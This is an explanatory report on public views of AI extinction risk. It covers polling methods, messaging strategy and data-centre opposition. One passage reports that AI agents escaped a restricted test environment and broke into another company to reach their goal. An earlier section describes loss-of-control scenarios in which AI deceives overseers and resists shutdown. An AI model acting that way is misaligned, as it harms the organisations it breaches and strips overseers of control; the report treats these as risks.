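# Public views of AI extinction risk, and how to talk to lay audiences about AI safety and data centres

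## The claim that AI could kill everyone, and how opinion about it is measured

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Researchers and a small circle of writers argued over it for years while few other people paid attention. By the autumn of 2026, senators were talking about it, a single post on the subject had drawn more than 100 million views, and pollsters were asking the public about it as an ordinary survey question. In the same year, Americans turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their systems. People who want AI to be safer now disagree about what to tell the public and whether public anger at data centres helps them. Much of that disagreement is about how lay audiences respond, which surveys and experiments can at least partly settle.

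### What the claim is

The claim is mostly about systems that do not exist yet, in particular superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such AI might kill everyone in two main ways.

One is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from that year's international safety report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The paper adds that this need not lead to extinction, since people might survive in a world they no longer control.

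The claim does not require AI to be malicious. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake is harmless in a game, but it becomes dangerous if the system can also deceive its overseers, plan over long periods and resist shutdown, and if someone has given it access to critical systems such as power grids or bank accounts. The people most worried expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that its abilities grow faster than anyone can check them.

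The other route is human misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says powerful AI could make it easier to develop biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks and cripple infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Most attacks of this kind would fall far short of killing everyone, so extinction by misuse would require an extreme case, such as an engineered pandemic.

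Some of the people who make the claim build the technology themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes other than everyone dying. These figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened. They also cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them makes little sense. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026 with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave no figure for loss of control and called its likelihood, nature and timing uncertain.

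### How it reached the public

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement was meant to "open up discussion", and on the day it was published the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

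*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues more bluntly that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, every person on Earth will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has studied the problem for two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that sufficiently capable systems will develop their own goals, that these goals will conflict with human ones, and that humans would lose. The book went on sale on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) says that a main aim of the book was to get everyone talking about the situation, not only policymakers and technical people.

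In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted environment during a test of their cybersecurity skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did this to achieve the goal the test had set them. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recounts that Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, about a week apart from OpenAI's. Both companies paused some of their testing. Nobody died, and the incident provides little direct evidence about extinction, but it gave people a real example of AI agents getting out of the environment their developers had put them in.

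On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger personally put the risk at over 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

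Both men added qualifications that spread less widely than the claim itself. According to the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

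Axios counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post within the week, and Fortune (2026) soon put the figure above 150 million. X counts a view each time a post is displayed on a screen, so these figures don't show how many people saw the post or whether they agreed with it. Still, they are far higher than those for two earlier resignations over safety that Lichtenberg (2026) uses as comparisons in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million in two days. Although the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg says the audience had, in large part because of data centres.

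### Data centres as the face of AI

Data centres predate the AI boom and house the computers behind email, video streaming and online games. Newer ones also contain specialised chips for training AI models and answering users. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026) reports at least 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 3,000 more under construction or planned, many of them big, windowless and developed in secrecy.

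Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, estimates that data centres could use between 9.5% and 15.3% of US electricity by 2030. People also complain about how much water they use. US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and perhaps 211 billion more through the power stations that supply them. But Axios points out that cattle farming and golf courses use more water than data centres do.

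Opposition to data centres blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Brookings interprets data centres as a proxy through which people express their views of AI, because they are its most visible form. Towns can also refuse building permits for data centres, while they have no say over whether a company trains a new model.

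The proxy reading may be too simple, though. Route Fifty's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026) counts more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing some 1,500 planned centres, and describes them as separate fights that happen to coincide. Some people come to meetings worried about light pollution, others about greenhouse gases, and some about humanity's survival. A poll that finds 70% against a local data centre combines people with all of these concerns.

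### How pollsters measure opinion

Pollsters question some people and infer what everybody thinks, so a poll's accuracy depends heavily on how they find those people. Random sampling is the better method. In the United States, pollsters usually draw addresses at random from the postal service's list of nearly all homes, invite people by letter to join a panel, and then survey them online. Opt-in panels are cheaper and consist of people who volunteered, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys.

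Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels of each kind, with nearly 30,000 American adults in total, on 28 measures that have good official figures. The probability-based panels, which are recruited at random, were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the extra error came from people who click through for the reward and say yes to almost anything. In a separate check, Pew asked a random sample a question from an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In the random sample, 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

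Careless respondents distort polls on extinction most when few people hold the belief being measured. If 8% of a sample says yes to everything, a view that 3% of people hold will show up at about 11%, nearly four times the true figure, while a view that half of them hold will show up at 54%. Careless respondents can therefore make it seem that a small group holds a view when nobody does, but they cannot by themselves make a small minority look like a majority.

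Pollsters of both kinds then correct their samples by weighting. If graduates make up 50% of those who answered but 35% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. This works for traits the pollster knows about, but even the random panels in Pew's comparison overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points after weighting, because people who follow politics are also more willing to answer surveys. Such people have probably also heard more about AI risk.

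The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a random sample of 1,000 people, AAPOR (2016), the American pollsters' professional association, gives the sum as

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

The two 0.5s represent an even split between yes and no, where chance error is greatest. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. If 50% of the sample says yes, the figure for all adults probably lies between 46.9% and 53.1%. Weighting widens this range. In the example with the graduates, the margin grows only to 3.2 points, but real polls weight on many traits at once, and the increase is often larger.

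Estimates for smaller groups are much less certain. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 within such a poll. The change between two separate polls of 1,000 has a margin of about 4.4 points, because both polls contain chance error, so a three-point rise between August and September might be due to chance. AAPOR also warns that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls. Any plus-or-minus figure reported for an opt-in poll rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

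### What a poll answer means

Even a survey with a perfect sample can mislead if readers infer too much from the answers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, separate what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do, and find that most survey questions cover only what people think. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity, yet feel little alarm and vote based on grocery prices. Their vote reflects salience, which is how important people rank an issue relative to others.

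Salience is easy to measure badly. In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans about a list of 16 national worries that did not include AI, so nobody could choose it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) nevertheless treats AI's absence as significant. An open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", is a fairer test, though a harder one for any new issue to pass.

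The wording of a question also affects the answers. People with no settled opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Framing is a broader effect, in which answers change depending on which aspect of a subject the question presents. For example, a question about a data centre can mention either jobs and tax revenue or electricity bills, and both versions can be accurate.

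To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers need a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to read different texts, or no text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the text. Without it, the difference could have other causes. People who read Coxon's post may have been worried already, and polls taken before and after 8 September measured the combined effect of his post, the news coverage and the politicians' replies. Lichtenberg's account of why the post spread has the same weakness, since nobody can test whether it would have spread without the quarrel over data centres. He also offers a rival explanation, that people took up the warning because they could see so many others doing so.

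Experiments also have limits. If 1,000 people are split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 percentage points, so a small study will miss modest effects. Most experiments also measure opinion minutes after people read a text they would never have chosen. Many researchers use opt-in panels to save money. Random assignment works within these panels, but the size of the effect may not carry over to the public. The polling firm Langer Research Associates (2026) cites work by Pape and Price which found that question wording shifts answers more in opt-in panels than in random ones. Message tests, which ask people which statement they find most persuasive, show which statement people like but not whether it changes their opinion.

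### What people disagree about

There are roughly four views on what to tell the public. Yudkowsky and Soares want the extinction risk stated outright. Others would base the case for safety rules on harms people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children and higher power bills. Some would campaign on data centres, because people are already angry about them. The fourth view is that the public needs reassurance, because the warnings are exaggerated or serve the companies that issue them.

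The people who hold these views want different things, and polling can't resolve that. But they also make different guesses about how many people already believe AI could end humanity, and whether hearing the argument makes people want action or tune out. They disagree about which messages and speakers persuade, and whether opposition to a data centre has much to do with AI safety. All of them except the reassurers need some reason to think that a worried public will act.

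## Whether to lead with extinction or with harms people already feel

Most campaigners on both sides of this argument fear that AI might kill everyone. Those who would lead with jobs and children hope the laws they win will make that less likely. They disagree with those who would lead with extinction about what the public will listen to and what kind of law will result.

### Saying it plainly

Three groups have published their reasons for talking openly about extinction. MIRI wants governments to shut down work worldwide on the most capable AI until someone knows how to do it safely. ControlAI, a non-profit with staff in Britain, the United States and Canada, wants an international ban on superintelligence. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests for a pause.

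MIRI (2024) explained that there was room for somebody candid, because many other organisations were already making a milder case and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences had grown numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when they were being manipulated. Its main argument was that a worldwide shutdown is such an enormous thing to ask of any government that only the full reason could persuade one to do it. MIRI expected some people to stop inviting it to meetings, and accepted that.

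A country that stopped developing the most capable AI would give up money and military advantage, and no government would do that to stop chatbots giving bad advice. The argument from size therefore shows that governments must hear about extinction risk at some point, but it might still be better to tell voters something else first. MIRI's main audience was in fact policymakers and their advisers. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents, but it left protests and grassroots work to others.

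Those who favour leading with extinction also expect a milder message to produce weaker laws. MIRI feared that legislatures would weaken most bills into compromises that did nothing. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour make the same point for ControlAI (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They expect pressure for half-measures at every stage, and think that only people who believe human survival depends on a ban will resist it. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, but has worked only on extinction since the end of 2024. It now counts staff time spent promoting topics such as job loss as a failure.

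Nate Soares of MIRI advised the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. They instead wrote a bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought politicians had treated AI as an ordinary industry that regulation would hold back, and he found this understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report. He conceded that the episode was consistent with both views, so it was not evidence for either over the other.

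Soares's suspicion about timid bills also applies to quiet experts. If researchers believed their work could kill everyone, an outsider would expect them to say so all the time. According to Miotti and colleagues, politicians find it "weak and almost fake" when a researcher with this belief has only signed one statement. They also complain that AI companies soften their language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator asked whether he had meant jobs, Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

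People who warn about AI while building it raise the same doubt. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reported that, after Coxon resigned, Anthropic employee Samuel Marks said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. That is a coherent reason to stay, though many listeners will find a resignation more convincing.

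Some campaigners decide this question on grounds of honesty, whatever the results. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that many people would call it dishonest to work on AI policy and believe in extinction risk without making that belief abundantly clear. PauseAI forbids "tactical self-censorship" in its *Communication Strategy*, arguing that if every group holds back, nobody is left to tell the truth. It also tells its members to stress uncertainty, never to say that AI will take over, and to acknowledge the harm AI already does. But a group can be open about extinction without leading with it. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* advises spokespeople to start with "what people already see", such as AI replacing customer service jobs, and then to explain that companies are building far more powerful systems.

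ControlAI offers the most evidence that speaking plainly about extinction works. Its staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times. They report that most of these lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk, and that about half of the British lawmakers they briefed later backed their campaign. Alfour counted 112 British supporters in early 2026. Their support showed that policy experts had been wrong to tell him he could not talk to politicians about extinction at all.

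The signatures are weaker evidence for anything beyond that. A commenter under Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign statement asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban, so a lawmaker could sign it while wanting something much milder than a ban. Lawmakers who accept a briefing from campaigners are also unlikely to be typical of lawmakers, let alone of the public.

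### Beginning with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for leading with harms people already feel. They come from the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI's risks, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Writing in November 2025, two months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, they use its title as an example of a message that may well fail. They accept that the risk of extinction is real, but argue that most people cannot engage with it, for three psychological reasons, and that the same reasons explain why stories about jobs and children would do better.

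Trippenbach and colleagues begin with how people avoid thinking about their own death, drawing on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. It holds that awareness of death makes people deeply anxious, and that they manage the anxiety by protecting their self-esteem and holding tightly to the beliefs of their culture. A reminder of death should therefore make them defensive and less willing to change their minds. The researchers infer that a blunt warning catches people's attention but then triggers this defence, so most of them dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction.

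The evidence for terror management theory has weakened. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. In the original experiment, published in 1994, people who had written about death favoured the pro-American writer more strongly. The new laboratories did not reproduce this result, even when they followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, replied that the effect reappeared in the laboratories that had followed the advice, once those with too few participants were excluded. Haaf and colleagues then reran the analysis under many different choices about whom to include, and found that the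 data mostly counted against the effect.

One failed replication does not disprove the theory, but even the original result was about how warmly people rate an essay writer, which is very different from refusing to believe a warning about AI. If fear makes people hold more firmly to their existing beliefs, one of those beliefs might be a distrust of technology companies. The paper's best example of a story that did move the public is also about death. Adam Raine was a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. If reminders of death make people turn away, parents should have turned away from his case, but it drew enormous interest.

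The next barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year goes from 1 to 2 in the first year and reaches 1,024 after ten. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will guess 11. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments dating back to 1975, and later work in which educated people showed this bias even when they knew about it. They argue that if AI speeds up its own improvement, accurate forecasts will feel unrealistic to most people. Their example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that got press coverage but led to little public action.

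This is solid psychology, but it mainly concerns how soon people expect powerful AI, and less whether they think it would be dangerous. Coxon's post gave a date, so readers did not have to project a trend themselves. Job losses also depend on how fast AI improves, so the bias should make people underestimate those too, which leaves little reason to lead with extinction rather than job losses, or the reverse.

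The last barrier is that extinction by AI is unlike anything people have experienced. The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember words better when they have had to consider whether the words describe them. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it from memory to attention and belief, and argue that people struggle to engage with a danger outside their own experience. That may well be true, but the memory experiments do not establish it. The argument is also in tension with the point about death, which requires people to take the warning very personally. One could answer that people relate to the prospect of dying but not to swarms of nanomachines. In that case the problem is elaborate scenarios, and a plainer warning might avoid it.

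On this account, a vivid example close to people's own lives should work instead. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of a case, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The search data is illustrative, as they say, but it at least shows real people reacting to real stories about AI.

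This advice is awkward because the paper recommends such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A commenter under Alfour's post objected that campaigns on current issues often slide into somewhat dishonest scaremongering. The heuristic also allows for larger harms once people can point to an example. In November 2025 nobody could point to AI agents breaking out of a test and into another company, but after July 2026 they could.

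Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to messages about AI. Their survey of 1,063 Americans, in which extinction was the least persuasive of six themes, is separate evidence, and its findings could hold even if the psychological explanation is wrong.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it also threatens mass death and did produce a mass movement. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, showed ordinary people in the Midwest dying after a nuclear attack. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that drew attention to an issue and mobilised people. In a footnote, they say it worked because nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Two cities had suffered nuclear attacks, schoolchildren knew the pictures, and many millions of people had lived through the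 bombing of the Second World War.

This answer defends the point about personal experience but weakens the point about death. If people shut out reminders of their own death, a film full of burned and dying families should have repelled them, and real memories of bombing should have strengthened that reaction. The footnote implies that people can face mass death when they can picture it. The footnote also fits Europe and Asia better than the film's audience, because few Americans had ever been bombed.

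The film may be a poor example for either side. Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, polled Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions. The narrower claim that people need something concrete to imagine is more plausible. MIRI doubts that campaigners can provide this with demos, because it thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the most worrying abilities, it will be too late.

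### From everyday worry to law

The political half of the argument starts from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI itself below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. But 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that AI can become a higher political priority by becoming linked to things people already care about.

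AI's place on the agenda matters because lobbyists and officials largely settle issues that voters pay little attention to, and the AI industry has plenty of lobbyists. If parents, workers and others all press for action at once, politicians have a reason to give them something. Trippenbach and colleagues call this "policy demand". They would begin with two groups that already vote and take part in civic action: about 20 million heavy users of AI who fear for their own jobs, and about 31 million generally more affluent people who worry about society as a whole.

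The final step is the hardest. A campaign about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. Once those rules exist, governments can also use them against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues say this will not happen by itself. A campaign might produce only age limits and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving governments rules they could use against those larger dangers.

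The main objection to their strategy is that even a successful campaign might not reduce extinction risk. An age limit on chatbots does not affect how a company trains its next model. A test before release comes too late if the system escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Miotti goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that even slowing the whole race to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat.

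Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that politicians don't pass laws against a powerful industry unless they feel pressure to, and that an inspectorate set up for one purpose can take on another. The strength of this reply depends on what it would take to prevent extinction, which people who study AI disagree about. If only a ban would work, audits achieve little, and campaigning for them may waste time. But if each layer of testing and reporting lowers the danger somewhat, a law passed to protect children is also worth having because it reduces the risk of extinction.

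Both sides cite the environmental movement. Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a model, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into a lasting political agenda. Miotti and colleagues treat it as a warning. They say campaigners recruited everyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which would have helped with climate change. Both accounts could be true, because a broad coalition can win many laws and still fail, as the plain speakers fear, on the problem some of its members care about most.

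### Warnings that sound like science fiction

A more immediate problem with plain warnings is that people may laugh at them. PauseAI concedes in its own strategy that the gut response to such an extreme scenario is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". Trippenbach and colleagues add that most people know the idea from films such as *The Terminator*, so they associate even a serious argument with killer robots and heroes.

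PauseAI's remedy is to cite scientists and surveys of experts. Soares recommends confidence. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of the belief teaches them to find it shameful. If they scoff, he would ask what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies do not. He wants speakers to be bold about content, but grants that an arrogant tone can put people off. His evidence is mostly the praise his book received before publication. Five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached praised it strongly, but most elected officials declined to comment. He admits that the sample is partly filtered.

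Senator Ted Cruz is a small example of a change in tone. Soares recalls him asking Elon Musk, rather dismissively, about "killer robots annihilating humanity" on a podcast in 2025. In September 2026, Cruz said on a daytime television show, "This is scary stuff." The films may even have helped some people understand the risk. The L.A. Times column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) explained it by telling readers to pick whichever of *The Matrix*, *Terminator* or *War Games* they liked.

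Some people take the warning very seriously, which can also cause problems. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man had written about extinction risk and posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One arrest cannot show that such messages cause violence, but a group that tells people everyone may die has good reason to offer them lawful ways to act.

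### September 2026

The evidence available when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote supported their view. Around 60% of people in various polls said they worried about losing control of AI, but very few searched for "AI extinction" and there was no mass movement. As late as March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

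Then Coxon resigned, and within days dozens of members of Congress from both parties were promoting plans to regulate AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists proposals for a federal agency, compulsory "kill switches" and a special session of Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". But President Trump told reporters he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

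This makes it hard to argue that extinction cannot get onto the political agenda. Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology policy, told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. ControlAI had been saying something similar, that lawmakers had never really heard the argument and so had not rejected it.

But September doesn't isolate the effect of plain words, which Yudkowsky had used for years with little success. Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, he spoke two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and he reached people who were already angry about AI for other reasons. He may also have had professional help. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* cites a report in Pirate Wires that a communications firm tried to book an interview for him the day after he resigned. The firm's clients have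 included Yudkowsky. Coxon told a television host that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign.

The wider public's response is less clear than that of politicians. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to senators that quoted the warnings, had 29,455 signatures in October. Coxon's post had far more views, though signing a petition takes more effort than viewing a post. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, which asks people to telephone their representatives, used both strategies, mentioning energy bills and the threat to humanity in the same paragraph. Trippenbach and colleagues were asking for sustained pressure from voters, and a few weeks of alarm is too short a period to tell whether voters are applying it. Politicians may need that pressure even when they are convinced. PauseAI recounts that a member of the European Parliament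 agreed with its case but told the group she could not act without public support.

The bills also complicate the case for talking plainly about extinction. John Thune, who leads the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar were writing one on catastrophic risks. Klobuchar said it would make developers work with government experts to test their models, which is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues hoped to get by talking about children. So the most widely read extinction warning yet added momentum to a fairly mild bill, and the Hindustan Times saw little sign that Congress would pass any law. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a proposal for an outright ban the week before Coxon resigned, and Miotti reports that Alex Sobel introduced another in the British Parliament on the day of the resignation. Both fit MIRI's expectation that only people who talk about extinction will ask for a ban, but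 neither had become law.

### What the two sides would need to find out

The deepest factual disagreement is about why the years before 2026 were quiet. ControlAI believes that people had not heard the argument, in which case those who hear it for the first time should become more worried and readier to act. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people had heard it and disengaged, in which case most first-time listeners should be unmoved or become defensive. An experiment can test which view is right if it measures what people do as well as what they say they believe. It can also test whether talking about extinction distracts people from current harms.

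The harms-first strategy needs evidence about what happens to people after they join. A parent who signs up to make chatbots safer might come to support limits on superintelligence, or might be satisfied once chatbots check users' ages. Trippenbach and colleagues use the environmental analogy to support the first possibility, but they have no data on people making that shift. The plain speakers need to know whether their warning works when an ordinary campaigner gives it, or only when it comes from someone who has just left an AI company.

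## Whether to campaign on data centres for the sake of AI safety

Opponents of data centres already fill public meetings, press their politicians and sometimes defeat a very large company, which is what AI safety campaigners hope their own supporters will do. Some people who fear extinction from AI therefore want to join the opponents. Others expect an alliance to slow AI very little, and worry that it would associate their warning with bad statistics.

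### What the moratorium bill would do

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres, the most ambitious attempt to combine the two causes. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office described the moratorium as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or uses liquid cooling. Centres already in operation could keep running.

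The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and had expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and make the companies share their wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and nearby communities could refuse them. Preventing job losses alone might take Congress many years, so the temporary halt could last a long time. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

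Extinction is a small part of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill opens with ten quotations and examples from prominent people. Most are about jobs, and one is Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes everyone out. The bill doesn't ban any models, and companies could keep training new ones in their existing data centres. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), her office listed "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate text has the future of humanity. She mentioned "existential harm", but after surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), published by PBS, the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in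 either chamber.

### Why join the opposition

Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, called moratoria on data centres a strategic blunder for the left in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). She expected a halt to concentrate wealth further and push the burdens of data centres onto places with weaker laws and cheaper labour. She preferred to regulate AI as a public utility. Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, and Saul Levin, an environmental organiser from Michigan, answered her in a 2026 Guardian article that defended the local fights against data centres.

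Taylor replied in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* that she liked the idea of democratic control, but that people need leverage to get it. A data centre gives them leverage because it needs land, electricity and often a permit from a county board whose members live nearby. Taylor calls data centres "local chokepoints" for this reason.

She also thinks the fights create new political friendships. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, she described a group chat with opponents from 45 states, and neighbours who had voted differently but found they objected to the same data centre. Her answer to people who call the strategy whack-a-mole was that even if another project appears elsewhere, the people who met while fighting the first one still know each other.

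Taylor's view of extinction suggests how a conversation about wider risks might go. She regards much of the talk about superintelligence as science fiction. But she believes Amodei and Musk when they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 25%, and finds it "demented" that they consider this an acceptable risk. She has concluded that the companies need restraining, even though she doesn't accept most of the usual argument for this.

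William Lawrence, who co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement, went further. He won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August 2026, partly by speaking to fears about data centres, and then used the attention to talk about AI itself. After Coxon resigned, Common Dreams reported, Lawrence said that even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. He called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction.

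Safety campaigners could also ask for something in return for their help, such as a clause in a county's data centre ban that forbids companies to offer untested AI models there. A court could well strike the clause down, but by then residents would have had a reason to ask what an untested model is.

### Whether it would slow AI down

Andy Masley, who writes about the environmental effects of AI and also fears advanced AI, makes the fullest case against joining campaigns to block data centres. He calls his views on the politics speculative and says he would change them if he saw good arguments. His main practical objection is that blocked projects move. America has plenty of empty land, and when one county rejects a data centre, others are usually competing for it. His impression is that the big companies usually go elsewhere rather than fight.

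Some supporters of a moratorium agree that local resistance can move a project instead of stopping it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recounts in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* how a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line, and concludes that the halt has to be national.

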